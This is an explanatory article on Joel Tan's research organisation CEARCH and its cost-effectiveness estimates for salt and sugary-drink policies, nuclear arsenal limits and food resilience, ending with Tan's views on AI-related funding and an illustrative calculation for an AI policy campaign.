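# Joel Tan, CEARCH and the cost-effectiveness of AI policy work

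## What CEARCH does and how it measures policy campaigns

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH, pronounced "search") is a small research and grantmaking organisation that tries to find the causes where a given sum of money does the most good. It is known for its cost-effectiveness estimates, and its strongest recommendations are for policy advocacy on salt, sugary drinks, and food supplies after a nuclear or volcanic winter. Policy advocacy means paying people to persuade or help a government to adopt, keep or enforce a policy. CEARCH has no known published estimate for AI policy, and the page on CEARCH at the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, listed none as of 31 July 2026. Any such estimate would probably start from the method CEARCH uses for health campaigns.

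Joel Tan founded CEARCH in 2022 through the incubation programme of Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people start new charities. Tan worked in Singapore's civil service and then as a consultant in political, economic and policy research. Some of the inputs to CEARCH's estimates, such as how long a ministry takes to reply, rest partly on Tan's own experience of government.

According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research* page, CEARCH has listed 650 causes, researched around 20 of them and picked out three as especially cost-effective. It also makes grants, including $100,000 to a Philippine organisation working on salt reduction.

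### Three rounds of research

Tan (2022) wrote in *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH)* that the reason for starting the organisation was that nobody had searched widely for causes and then compared them all by one method. Tan told a commenter that if a thousand people studied a thousand causes, their results would not be comparable.

CEARCH measures benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to death or illness. Its main measure of a programme is the expected number of DALYs averted per $100,000 spent. CEARCH also converts economic gains into DALYs. In its early work on salt, it treated doubling one person's economic consumption for a year as equal to averting 0.21 DALYs.

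The calculation has the form

MEV = t × Σ (p × m × s × c)

where MEV stands for marginal expected value. Inside the sum, p is the probability that a benefit or cost occurs, m its moral weight for each person, s the number of people it affects at any one time, and c how long it lasts. Added up, these terms give the size of the whole problem. The factor t is the share of that problem which an extra unit of money solves.

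CEARCH then compares the result with the charities that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends most highly. In the founding post, Tan estimated that developing vaccines against fungal disease would avert 1,104 DALYs per $100,000, about 1.7 times as many as a top GiveWell charity. That figure and the others in the post imply a benchmark of roughly 640 DALYs per $100,000, or a little over $150 for each healthy year.

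CEARCH first writes a shallow report on a cause, based on one week of desk research. If the cause looks at least ten times as cost-effective as a top GiveWell charity, CEARCH spends two weeks on an intermediate report, which includes interviews with experts. If the cause still meets that threshold, CEARCH writes a deep report. The founding plan allowed four weeks for this, with more interviews and, where useful, surveys and commissioned modelling.

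The bar is high because Tan expects estimates to fall as research deepens. A more detailed account of how a programme works has more steps, and the programme can fail at each one. More research also turns up side benefits, but these tend to be small and uncertain compared with the main health effect. In its intermediate report on hypertension, CEARCH added a statistical reason that economists call the optimizer's curse. The causes that look best after a quick study do so partly because errors happened to favour them, and closer study removes those errors.

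### A salt campaign, step by step

Hypertension, or high blood pressure, was the first cause to go through all three rounds. The proposal is to lobby governments to adopt the World Health Organization's recommended package of measures for cutting salt, and to help them carry it out. According to Tan's *Deep Report on Hypertension*, updated in August 2025, hypertension caused 231 million DALYs in 2024, plus an economic loss equal to 748 million people each forgoing a doubling of income.

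Next comes the effect of the policies on what people eat. After marking down the published studies for bias and for doubts about whether their results carry over to other countries, Tan expects the following cuts in sodium per person per day:

- 226 mg from making manufacturers reformulate food
- 77 mg from a sodium tax
- 53 mg from labels on the front of packs
- 35 mg from public education
- 23 mg from changing menus in places such as schools and hospitals

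Together, the five policies would cut sodium intake by 414 mg a day. According to a model CEARCH commissioned from an epidemiologist, a worldwide cut of 100 mg a day lowers the burden of hypertension by 0.1%. If every country adopted all five policies, they would therefore remove about 0.4% of the burden, or somewhat under a million DALYs a year. For one country of average size, the gain would be about 5,000 DALYs a year, not counting any economic benefit.

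Advocacy usually fails, and Tan puts the chance of success at 9%. The deep report reaches this figure by combining the record of past campaigns (an "outside view") with reasoning about the particular case (an "inside view"). *Shallow Report on Hypertension* (Tan, 2022) illustrates the method. For the outside view, Tan averaged three comparisons to get 12%: a long-running Thai campaign for a salt tax, the share of countries with a salt-reduction strategy that had gone on to tax sodium, and the success rate of lobbying for tobacco taxes. For the inside view, he considered evidence such as an Irish poll in which 42% supported a salt tax, and settled on 17%. The combined estimate was 13%, which fell to 3% in the intermediate round and is 9% in the current deep report. The final cost-effectiveness estimate is directly proportional to this probability, and the outcome of a single campaign can't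 show which figure is right.

A government might have adopted a policy without any campaign, in which case advocates can claim credit only for the years by which they brought it forward. A commenter on the shallow report raised this, noting that if a campaign sped up salt taxes by just five years, the benefit would shrink from about 12 billion DALYs to 1.2 billion. CEARCH introduced a discount for this in the next round. The deep report puts the chance that any given country adopts such policies without a campaign at 1% a year. If that rate held steady, there would be about a 60% chance that a country still lacked them after fifty years, so a successful campaign keeps credit for most of its effect for a long time. The shallow report also allows for repeal at 0.4% a year, a rate Tan took from the history of taxes on sugary drinks.

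Cost is the last input, and Tan set out the first estimate in full. It gave equal weight to two benchmarks, the annual income of World Action on Salt, Sugar and Health, an established campaign group, and the cost of a two-person start-up charity at $50,000 per person. Assuming one year of lobbying per country, this came to $123,000. Government spending on the new tax added only $14,000. The full amount would be tens of millions of dollars for an average country, but Tan counted it only in proportion to the campaign's chance of success. Tan then discounted it heavily, assuming that an average government's dollar does far less good than a dollar that would otherwise go to a top charity. Tan acknowledged that this assumption was the reason the result was so high, but thought that without it the campaign would still be around ten times as good as GiveWell's charities.

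The shallow report's estimates multiply out to 190,927 DALYs per $100,000, about 300 times GiveWell's cost-effectiveness. The intermediate report's figure was about a quarter of that. CEARCH said the biggest reason for the drop was possibly the costing, which now allowed for three years of lobbying per country instead of one. The deep report estimated 23,168 DALYs per $100,000, or about $4 per healthy year, which Tan puts at around 30 times GiveWell's cost-effectiveness.

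### The sugary drinks tax

*Deep Report on Diabetes* (Tan, 2023) makes a companion estimate for type 2 diabetes. It recommends advocacy for a 20% tax on sugar-sweetened drinks, again with a 9% chance of success. The tax would cut consumption by 12%, and eliminating the drinks would reduce diabetes by 3%, so the tax would remove a little under 0.4% of the burden. The current estimate is 40,422 DALYs averted per $100,000, around 50 times the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's top charities.

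| Round | Salt policy: DALYs per $100,000 | GiveWell multiple | Sugary drinks tax: DALYs per $100,000 | GiveWell multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 190,927 | 300 | 634,277 | 1,000 |
| Intermediate | 49,419 | 80 | 11,036 | 20 |
| Deep (current) | 23,168 | 30 | 40,422 | 50 |

The salt estimates fall at each round, as Tan's theory predicts, but the diabetes estimates do not. *Shallow Report on Diabetes Mellitus Type 2* (Tan, 2023) began with an estimate of about 1,000 times GiveWell, which then collapsed and later more than tripled. Deeper research can therefore raise an estimate as well as lower it, at least after the initial optimism has been corrected.

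The drinks tax is rated more cost-effective than the salt package, even though diabetes directly causes 81 million DALYs a year, about a third of the burden of hypertension, and the two policies have about the same proportional effect and chance of success. Replying to a critic of the diabetes report, Tan pointed to adjustments outside the basic chain: the tax also prevents heart disease, it has economic effects, and advocates can choose the countries where a win is worth most.

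The choice of country can matter more than anything else in the model. AIM's *Advocacy for salt intake reduction*, from the organisation behind Charity Entrepreneurship, puts the benefit of a salt campaign at 866 DALYs per $1,000 in Indonesia and 13.8 in Georgia, a sixtyfold difference for the same policy. The 90% interval for Indonesia runs from slightly below zero to 3,045.

Daniel Filan, a commenter on the EA Forum, objected to how CEARCH valued the freedom to buy sugary drinks. CEARCH had surveyed 16 people, recruited mainly through the forum, and their answers implied that the loss of freedom from a complete ban would be equivalent to about 0.001 DALYs per person per year. Filan calculated that the health gain from a ban, spread over the world's population, was only about 0.0006, so on those numbers the loss of freedom would more than cancel the benefit. Tan agreed that the original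 adjustment almost certainly contained a mistake and reworked it. Averaging the answers differently reduced the loss from 0.001 to 0.0002, and Tan reduced it further because a tax is milder than a ban and because small losses of freedom matter less to people who have plenty of it. Filan thought this last reduction was far too large. The current report puts the total loss of freedom at 0.4% of the health benefit, compared with 8% for salt. The 0.4% is mostly Tan's judgement, because the survey had so few respondents and the choice of average changed the result fivefold.

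### Why Tan marks the results down

CEARCH's grants are nominally 30 to 50 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, but GiveWell estimates individual items more conservatively and applies more downward adjustments. After an internal comparison, Tan concluded that CEARCH's figures may be up to three times too high relative to GiveWell's. His more cautious guess for the grants is 9 to 15 times, which is still highly uncertain. CEARCH's very small team would rather spend its time finding and funding other projects than matching GiveWell's rigour. Tan applies the correction only to comparisons with GiveWell, and does not think CEARCH's deep reports are systematically more optimistic than other evaluators' work.

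The ten-times bar also allows for error in CEARCH's estimates. Most of the money CEARCH moves comes from effective altruist donors who would otherwise have given to GiveWell's charities, so a recommendation does good only if the new cause is better than those charities. A cause that CEARCH estimates to be ten times as cost-effective as them may be closer to three times, which still leaves a margin.

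Even with a margin of that kind, the estimates are too imprecise to rank. On the EA Forum, a commenter named Nick objected that the uncertainty is too high for sorting causes by cost-effectiveness to be of much use. Tan agreed, and his answer was to use a threshold, as most grantmakers do. When CEARCH rates a health cause as at least ten times as cost-effective as GiveWell, Tan is fairly confident that the cause beats GiveWell in expectation, but he does not mean the multiple literally.

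On this reading, the gap between salt at 30 times the GiveWell benchmark and sugary drinks at 50 times is no reason to prefer one to the other, because it is smaller than the error Tan already allows for. Both estimates exceed the threshold. The salt estimate has already fallen tenfold since the shallow report, and another tenfold drop would leave it at about three times the benchmark.

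## How CEARCH has estimated policies against other catastrophes

Salt and sugar cause harm every year, and health statistics record it. A nuclear war or volcanic winter may never happen, so an estimate for a policy against one must also include the chance of the catastrophe in a given year. CEARCH has built several models of this kind, with results ranging from less than half the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's top charities to 5,000 times as much. An estimate for AI policy would probably take the same form.

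### Limiting nuclear arsenals

The 5,000 figure comes from *Shallow Report on Nuclear War (Arsenal Limitation)* (2023), in which CEARCH estimated the value of a campaign to limit the United States, Russia and China to 350 nuclear warheads each. China had roughly that many at the time, so the US and Russia would have to make deep cuts, while China would have to give up its planned expansion. Tan interviewed no experts because this was a shallow report.

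The annual chance of nuclear war combines five estimates:

- 1.4%, from how often countries have used nuclear weapons in war
- 2.21% for any nuclear attack, from US senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey of experts
- 0.39% for a nuclear war that kills at least a million people, from a 2008 expert survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom
- 0.4% for a state detonating a weapon that kills at least one person, from the forecasters of the Good Judgement Project
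- 0.00003% for a full-scale war, from Tan's own reasoning

For the last of these, Tan took the average rate at which any two countries go to war and assumed a 10% chance of each escalation, first to tactical weapons, then to strategic weapons and then to an all-out exchange. This tends to make the estimate too low, because it treats NATO and Russia as no more likely to start fighting than any other pair of countries. The first four estimates tend to be too high, because they include events that fall short of full-scale war. Tan weighted the five accordingly and got 0.6% a year. About two-thirds of that comes from the historical rate, which is based on the use of nuclear weapons in 1945, when no opponent could strike back.

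In the model, a nuclear war kills 3.22 billion people on average. Blast, fire and radiation kill 99.5 million of them. The other 3.12 billion starve in a nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Tan counted 29.3 DALYs for each death.

Preventing war also helps in later years, but by less and less. Tan reduced the benefit by 2% a year for the chance that a treaty collapses, based on how often the US and Russia have abandoned arms control treaties. The ageing of the population takes off another 0.4%, because older victims lose fewer healthy years. A further 0.06% covers the chance that an earlier nuclear war has already killed everyone, and 0.1% covers changes nobody can foresee. Tan left AI out of the extinction discount, because forecasts of how far advanced AI would endanger humanity were less precise than forecasts of its arrival. After an adjustment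 for population growth, the benefits add up to 52 times those of the first year:

3.22 billion deaths × 29.3 DALYs × 52 years × 0.64% a year ≈ 31 billion DALYs

Injuries and economic losses bring the total to 38.8 billion.

Tan estimated that the 350-warhead limit would remove 48% of this harm, assuming that harm rises in proportion to the number of weapons and that the limit does nothing about a war between India and Pakistan. The assumption of proportionality is generous to the limit. In an earlier nuclear model, CEARCH had assumed that each extra warhead kills fewer people than the last because attackers hit the largest cities first, which would mean that a treaty removes the least deadly warheads.

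With a 1.5% chance that the campaign succeeds, the expected share of the problem solved is about 0.7%. The cost is $17.6 million, the average of two benchmarks, which are ten years of spending by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), at $20.1 million, and a new charity with ten staff in each country for ten years, at $15 million. Tan added no cost for carrying out the policy, because smaller arsenals save governments money.

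CEARCH published a result of 3,341,695 DALYs averted per $100,000, but its stated inputs give only about half that. Solving 0.7% of the problem for $17.6 million means solving 0.00004 of it per $100,000, not the 0.00009 that CEARCH reported. The result should therefore be about 1.6 million DALYs, or 2,500 times GiveWell's benchmark. This discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty about whether the campaign would succeed.

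### How to average estimates that disagree

Tan derived the 1.5% from two estimates that differ by a factor of about eight million. For the outside view, Tan calculated the share of years in which past negotiations over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons produced a signed treaty, which was 17%. For the inside view, Tan put the chance of persuading each government, if the other two also agreed, at 0.7% for the US, 0.3% for China and 0.1% for Russia. Their product is 0.0000021%, or one in 48 million.

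Tan trusted the inside view more and gave it about ten times the weight. Its estimate is so close to zero that it adds almost nothing to the arithmetic mean whatever its weight, so the 1.5% is 17% divided by eleven.

David Denkenberger, co-founder of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), objected that numbers so far apart should be combined with a geometric mean, which averages their orders of magnitude. With Tan's weights, that puts the chance of success at about 0.00001%. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, calculated that the campaign would then be 3% as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Tan had written that the campaign would still beat GiveWell if its chance of success were a thousand times lower, but the geometric mean makes it about 170,000 times lower.

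Tan later came to favour geometric means when estimates differ because of their methods, and arithmetic means when the estimates reflect real differences, such as a programme that affects some people more than others. The two views of arms control are different methods of estimating one quantity, so under Tan's rule the published figure should have been based on a geometric mean.

The arithmetic mean still has some merit, because anyone who thinks there is one chance in eleven that the 17% is right should expect success about 1.5% of the time. But Tan gave good reasons to doubt the 17%. Governments tend to open talks when the politics already favour a deal, and in all these cases they acted on their own initiative, so the record doesn't show whether outsiders can get them to start. The inside view is probably too low because, as Denkenberger pointed out, the three governments would tend to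 make the same decision, and a cut by even one of them would reduce the damage. The real chance could lie almost anywhere between the inside view and 17%, and over much of that range the campaign is either far better than GiveWell's charities or worse than them.

CEARCH never took the idea to an intermediate report. Tan recalled that the reasons were doubts about whether advocacy could work and a suspicion that the estimate would fall, perhaps by a couple of orders of magnitude, because small changes in method changed it so much.

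### Whether fewer nuclear weapons would mean more conventional war

Nuclear weapons may deter ordinary wars, and CEARCH counted the loss of that deterrence as a harm. Tan used research by David Sobek, Dennis Foster and Samuel Robison to compare countries that had acquired nuclear weapons with countries that were only exploring the option. He applied the difference to six pairs of nuclear rivals and estimated that these weapons lower the chance of conventional war by 0.03% a year. The average war of the past century killed 311,000 people. On these numbers, the harm is less than 0.001% of the benefit.

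In CEARCH's first nuclear model, from October 2022, Tan had instead used particular wars, relying mainly on the Korean War for a conflict between the US and China. When a commenter questioned using such old wars, Tan admitted worrying about the Korean data and said a forecast for a war over Taiwan would have been better, but that hardly any existed. The switch to a century-wide average did not solve the problem. It cut the assumed deaths in a US-China war from 2.81 million to 311,000, though a war between two great powers would surely be deadlier than average.

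Tan also replied that the benefits of avoiding nuclear war far outweigh such details, which is true within the model. If the average conventional war killed 31 million people, and nuclear weapons lowered the chance of one by 1% a year, losing that deterrence would cancel only about 2% of the benefit. But the benefit is that large because the model counts billions of deaths from famine in a nuclear winter. If the nuclear winter theory were wrong, the same pessimistic assumptions would cancel more than half of the benefit.

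The October 2022 model was for abolishing nuclear weapons, and it came to 248 DALYs per $100,000, about 40% of GiveWell's benchmark. CEARCH's estimate for limits was far higher, at 3.3 million, which it explained by saying that limits are more feasible, since Moscow and Washington have signed many arms control treaties, while no great power has ever disarmed. A change in how the evidence was weighted also contributed. For abolition, Tan put the chance of success at 0.000016%, relying almost entirely on the record of ICAN, which has not persuaded any nuclear power to disarm, and giving the chemical and biological weapons treaties next to no weight. For limits, CEARCH gave much more weight to those treaties and the nuclear ones.

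### From preventing war to surviving it

When Grilo raised the averaging problem again, Tan called the arsenal report "definitely superseded/out-of-date" and pointed to a forthcoming one by Stan Pinsent, a researcher at CEARCH. That report, *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter* (Pinsent, 2024), is about keeping people fed after smoke or volcanic particles suddenly block sunlight.

In the arsenal report, Tan had considered and rejected preparing the world's food supply. It might prevent all the starvation, but Tan judged that it would cost orders of magnitude more than a treaty. Denkenberger replied that nobody needs to rebuild the food system in advance, and that a few hundred million dollars of research and planning would greatly improve the odds.

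CEARCH first tested a narrow version of the idea. CEARCH's *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* values a $23 million pilot study of one food source that can do without normal harvests, such as seaweed or sugar made from plant fibre. In simplified form the calculation is:

98 billion DALYs × 0.87 × 0.00025 × 0.0066 × 17 ÷ $23 million

The first number is the toll of a severe loss of sunlight, and 0.87 is the fraction of it that will still be preventable when the study ends. The annual chance of the event is 0.00025, the pilot would reduce the toll by 0.0066 (0.66%), and the benefit lasts the equivalent of 17 years. The result is about 10,000 DALYs per $100,000, or 14 times GiveWell's benchmark. CEARCH also ran the model 3,000 times with uncertain inputs. The pilot did worse than GiveWell's top charities in 53% of the runs and at least ten times better in 18%, so the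 average depends on a minority of very good outcomes.

The dispute about averaging arose again over the probability that a large nuclear war causes a nuclear winter. Pinsent combined three estimates, 60%, 9% and 0.04%, into 20%. Grilo preferred a geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.6% and would cut the multiple from 14 to 2.5. Pinsent replied that CEARCH had by then adopted geometric means as its default, but that it would be overconfident to give an answer as low as 2% based on only three estimates, two of them made in-house. Even at 20%, the arsenal model looks too pessimistic, because Grilo calculated that Pinsent's figures imply famine deaths of about 6% of humanity in an average large nuclear war, whereas Tan's 3.12 billion is well over a third.

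For the final report, Pinsent moved from technology to policy. The proposal is to pay advocates about $1 million to persuade a few governments to plan for a global food shortage. The plans would cover keeping trade open, turning animal feed into food for people and distributing the available food. Pinsent put the chance that land would cool by at least 1°C at about 1 in 400 a year, with volcanoes as the main cause. On average, the experts CEARCH consulted gave two people working for five years a 25% chance of achieving a significant policy breakthrough in one country. Pinsent estimated that the campaign would avert 6,000 deaths in expectation and 24,000 DALYs per $100,000, which is around 30 times GiveWell's benchmark.

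Critics disagreed about whether the estimate was too high or too low. ALLFED thought nuclear war was more likely than Pinsent did, and expected it to involve more weapons and produce more smoke. Pinsent agreed that smoke mattered a great deal, because more pessimistic assumptions raised cooling at the 75th percentile from 0.66°C to 3°C. Grilo thought the estimate was about eight times too high, partly because experts overrate work in their own field and partly because the model exaggerates deaths from mild cooling. Grilo tested the model on the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora, and it gave about 27 million deaths worldwide. Historians' estimates for Indonesia reach 117,000 at most, and the recorded toll in Europe was about 65,000.

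Pinsent answered that most people in 1815 ate local food, whereas widespread export bans today could starve countries that depend on imports. The point about trade is fair, but the model assumes a 20% chance of such a breakdown even in a mild cooling, and Pinsent conceded that there is little evidence on how governments would respond. Grilo's corrected figure, about four times GiveWell's benchmark, is still somewhat optimistic.

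Preparation also carries risks similar to the deterrence problem. A country that expects to survive a nuclear winter might be more willing to use nuclear weapons, and its rivals might see its preparations as a sign of war. Pinsent thought presenting the policy as general food security would mostly avoid both risks.

| Policy | Date | Round | DALYs per $100,000 | GiveWell multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
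| Abolishing nuclear weapons | October 2022 | Shallow | 248 | 0.4 |
| Limiting nuclear arsenals | February 2023 | Shallow | 3,341,695 | 5,000 |
| Pilot study of a resilient food | Before July 2024 | Intermediate | 10,000 | 14 |
| Advocacy for food resilience | July 2024 | Deep | 24,000 | 30 |
| Salt policy | August 2023, updated 2025 | Deep | 23,168 | 30 |
| Sugary drinks tax | October 2023 | Deep | 40,422 | 50 |

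Arsenal limits rank first in the table, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that they are the most cost-effective option. Between the shallow and deep rounds, the estimate for salt fell eightfold and the one for sugary drinks fell sixteenfold. A similar fall would still leave arsenal limits first, at 200,000 DALYs or more. But no expert had checked the chance of success, and the choice of average alone can move arsenal limits from the top of the table to near the bottom. Tan suspected the estimate might fall a hundredfold, which would have put it at about 33,000 DALYs, among the health campaigns.

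CEARCH advised donors interested in global catastrophes to make grants for food resilience. When Tan wrote about this on the EA Forum, the advice had not led to any funding.

### Future lives

The arsenal model counts everyone who would be alive when a war broke out, including people not yet born. It leaves out people who would exist only because the campaign succeeded, such as the future children of those it saves. Tan calls this the more conservative, person-affecting view. On the totalist view, which counts all future people alike, each death averted leads to 6.4 extra lives, and the campaign would be worth 6.4 times as much. Tan notes that a similar multiplier applies to every cause that saves lives, and that it is larger for a child saved from malaria today than for someone saved from a nuclear war in a hundred years, because birth rates are higher now.

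Denkenberger objected that the multiplier is so small only because CEARCH applies the same discount for ever, whereas the risk of extinction should fall steeply if humanity gets through the next few centuries and spreads beyond Earth. Denkenberger estimated that even a 1% chance of settling the galaxy is worth around 10³³ expected lives. Tan replied that declining discount rates had made little difference in tests, partly because the constant 0.1% for unforeseen changes outweighs everything else in the long run. This is true, but it means the result depends on the 0.1% being permanent, and anyone who rejects a permanent discount will reject the result too. At that rate, a benefit in a thousand years keeps 37% of its value and one in ten thousand years keeps 0.005%.

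The same disagreement arose over asteroid defence. CEARCH's shallow estimate from October 2022 fell below the ten-times bar, and CEARCH did not research the cause further. Jason Matheny's analysis was more favourable, which Tan attributed to Matheny counting potential lives and not applying standard discounts. Tan had more doubts about leaving out the discounts than about counting potential lives.

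### Recovery after a catastrophe

For the multiplier, Tan also assumes that survivors would not have more children to make up for the dead, so a war would leave the population permanently smaller. Pinsent largely agreed in *Population After a Catastrophe*, arguing that people used to small families would not suddenly want five children, and that if they rebuilt industry quickly, birth rates would soon fall again. The population would peak well below today's level, leaving less time and fewer researchers to find a way to reverse long-term decline. Societies that halted the decline might do so through authoritarian rule or restrictive roles for women, or through a stronger shared concern for the future.

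Historical cases are of little help in predicting how populations change after a catastrophe. In a discussion of *Population After a Catastrophe*, Pinsent reviewed the Black Death and the Irish and Chinese famines, all of which struck societies that had not yet shifted to small families. Chinese fertility jumped after the famine but was falling again within a few years.

Tan has cited this work on the EA Forum as a reason to think that preventing extinction is less valuable than it would otherwise be. Pinsent's own conclusion was different: avoiding near-extinction should rank alongside avoiding extinction. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective* (2025), give a formula that helps to separate the two claims. Without discounting, the value of reducing the risk of a population shock is proportional to

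percentage of lives lost in the long run ÷ percentage of lives lost at once

For extinction, this ratio is 100 ÷ 100, or 1. For a disaster that kills 90% of people, it is 0 if the population recovers fully and 90 ÷ 90, also 1, if it never recovers. Doubt about recovery therefore raises the figure for the lesser disaster but not for extinction. Alexandrie and Eden write in a summary of the paper that the usual long-run case for putting extinction first depends on at least a partial recovery after other disasters. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, a commentary on the EA Forum, draws the same distinction in arguing that preventing extinction may be as valuable as its advocates claim and still not be the most cost-effective option.

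Tan's inference therefore holds in a relative sense, because extinction is no longer uniquely bad. It can also hold in an absolute sense in two situations. First, a policy might turn an extinction into a near-extinction, which saves less value if the survivors never rebuild. Second, humanity might be likely to suffer a lesser catastrophe later anyway, which reduces the value of the future that any policy protects. If a policy prevents extinction and nothing else goes badly wrong, doubts about recovery don't reduce its value.

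These doubts may not hold over very long periods. A commenter on Alexandrie and Eden's work argued that across 100,000 years or more, natural selection would favour people who want large families until the population recovered. Alexandrie agreed that this might happen and thought anyone should be very uncertain about it. Pinsent answers that children inherit only part of their parents' preference for large families, and that high-fertility groups tend to become more like everyone else as they grow.

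## What Tan has said about AI, and what an estimate would need

CEARCH has modelled nuclear war, asteroids and volcanic winters, but it has no known estimate for AI. Its public list of results, which Tan has shared on the EA Forum, has 24 entries on 22 causes, none of them about AI. Web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found no AI report from CEARCH. CEARCH keeps at least one analysis private because it contains confidential information, so an unpublished AI estimate may exist.

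CEARCH's *Longlist of Causes*, from June 2023, covers about 400 causes that might deserve research. Some are related to AI, including misaligned recommendation algorithms, autonomous weapons and whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). Inclusion shows only that CEARCH thought a topic was worth considering.

The lack of an estimate is not evidence that AI policy work would score poorly. CEARCH has published results for only a small fraction of the hundreds of causes it has listed. It left animal welfare off the longlist because it had no good way to weigh animals against people, and it warned readers not to conclude that animal causes are unimportant. Its global health grantmaking concentrates on policies against chronic disease, so AI may fall outside its main work. CEARCH's other results vary too widely to predict the figure. It estimated protective equipment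 for pandemics, advocacy for green aluminium and heat-tolerant crops at one to three times GiveWell's benchmark, and arsenal limits at 5,000 times.

### The exchange with 80,000 Hours

When Tan launched CEARCH in 2022, AI was already one of effective altruism's three big causes, along with global health and animal welfare. Tan complained that the movement had not chosen any of the three through systematic research. This complaint is about how AI became a priority, and it leaves open whether AI should be one.

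Tan commented most fully on AI in April 2024, when CEARCH published its *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*. "Meta" work does good indirectly, for example by recruiting people or evaluating charities. Between 2021 and 2023, funders gave $274 million to meta work for longtermism, which concerns long-run human welfare and includes work on AI, biosecurity and nuclear war. That was 65% of the meta funding CEARCH counted, and about four times the amount for global health.

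CEARCH took no side on whether this was the right balance. It wrote that the choice between longtermism and other causes depends on whether possible future people count morally, and on how far to trust theoretical reasoning when there is little empirical evidence. It also reported that critics of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, thought the organization's spending on catastrophic risks and community building was achieving little or might be accelerating AI risk.

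80,000 Hours is a charity that gives career advice and treats AI as the world's most pressing problem. Some of the people CEARCH interviewed doubted that its work had a clear positive impact, given how much it had spent. AGB, an interviewee and former major donor to 80,000 Hours, confirmed holding a similar view and explained in the comments why AI divides opinion about the charity. People who consider AI a lower priority think the charity draws talent away from better work, and AGB shared this worry. AGB did not share the other objection, held by some who think AI is the top priority, that the charity has led many people into jobs that make AI more powerful.

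Arden, who works at 80,000 Hours, replied with evidence that its advice does good. In the charity's own survey of 2,138 users, about half said it had increased the impact of their careers and 1% said it had reduced it. In the survey, 266 people said there was a more than 30% chance that 80,000 Hours had caused them to take a new job or graduate course. Arden acknowledged that people who had a bad experience may be less likely to answer such a survey.

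The charity also uses a measure called DIPY (discounted, impact-adjusted peak years), which estimates how many years of valuable work the charity has added by changing people's careers. Work that the charity considers more important gets more weight, and Tan called this impact adjustment "probably the single biggest driver of uncertainty" in the measure.

For example, suppose a careers charity leads ten people to spend a year on AI safety and ten to spend a year on global health, and that a year of health work counts as 1. If a year of AI work counts as 100, the total is 1,010. If AI work achieves nothing, the total for the same twenty people is 10. If each year of AI work does ten times as much harm as a year of health work does good, the total is −90.

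Tan gave two reasons why someone might choose a weight of zero or less. They might have doubts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Or they might fear, even if they are very worried about AGI, that bringing more people into the field makes things worse. Tan concluded that it is hard for an outside funder to be convinced that the charity is robustly cost-effective.

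Arden had already called the DIPY figures very rough and said the charity puts little weight on them. But the surveys don't avoid Tan's problem. Someone who moved into AI safety on the charity's advice will probably report a greater impact, and a funder who doubts the value of AI safety work has no reason to accept that answer.

David, a commenter who works on the EA Survey, gave a better reply. The survey asks people in the movement about their views and how they became involved. Among respondents who found effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, 29% gave global poverty the highest rating, almost the same share as among all respondents. The charity was the second-largest source of people who gave that rating, after personal contacts. A funder who gives AI work no weight could still value the charity for its recruits to other causes. AGB responded to this kind of evidence by arguing that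 influence isn't the same as impact, since people who care about poverty may still follow the charity's advice and leave work that helps the poor.

CEARCH did not investigate whether sending people to work at AI companies raises or lowers the risk. Tan said it had given the question low priority and left donors to weigh it. Arden said the charity sometimes recommends such jobs, depending on the role and the person, but was personally very worried about the question and thought the charity could be wrong. Some of the experts the charity had consulted flatly opposed taking these jobs.

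Tan also thought that 80,000 Hours should be more open about its focus, and guessed that at least 75% of its additional resources went to AGI and other catastrophic risks. Tan had donated to effective charities since 2014 but did not realise how much 80,000 Hours focused on AGI until joining Charity Entrepreneurship's programme. Jamie, a commenter who runs another organisation that recruits talent, pointed out that the 80,000 Hours website plainly ranks AI first among the world's problems. According to Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours* page, the charity began focusing explicitly on AGI in 2025.

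Jamie asked how an organisation could measure impact better. Tan agreed with the charity's approach in theory, but said that anyone using it should model the importance of each cause in great detail. For AI, that means estimating how much harm is at stake and how much of it the work can prevent.

### An illustrative calculation

The simplest estimate for an AI policy campaign would multiply four quantities:

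benefit = chance of catastrophe × share of that risk the policy removes × chance the campaign succeeds × DALYs at stake

The round figures below illustrate the arithmetic and don't come from Tan or CEARCH. Suppose that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, that the policy would remove 1% of that risk, and that the campaign has a 1% chance of getting the policy adopted. If 8 billion people would each lose 30 healthy years, the total loss would be 240 billion DALYs. The campaign would then avert 240,000 DALYs in expectation, or 2,400 per $100,000 if it cost $10 million.

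That is almost four times GiveWell's benchmark but well below CEARCH's threshold of ten times that benchmark, roughly 6,400 DALYs. The campaign would meet the threshold if any one of the three percentages were 2.7% instead of 1%. If two of them were ten times smaller or ten times larger, the result would be 24 or 240,000 DALYs, respectively.

| Assumptions | DALYs per $100,000 | GiveWell multiple |
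|---|---|---|
| 1% for each of the three percentages | 2,400 | 4 |
| Two of them ten times smaller | 24 | 0.04 |
| Two of them ten times larger | 240,000 | 375 |
| Policy arrives two years early, with the risk spread over twenty | 240 | 0.4 |
| 0.5% chance of an equally large increase in risk | 1,200 | 2 |
| 1% chance of an equally large increase in risk | 0 | 0 |

Errors of this size are quite possible. An estimate would have to take the chance of catastrophe from surveys, forecasts and theory, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes. Tan had already left AI out of the arsenal model's extinction discount because forecasts were imprecise.

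The share of the risk that a policy removes is even harder to estimate. CEARCH could base its salt estimate on studies of what people eat after a government acts, but nobody has observed how much a law reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe. The chance of success can at least be compared with CEARCH's figures for other work, such as 1.5% for arsenal limits and 25% for a breakthrough on food resilience in one country.

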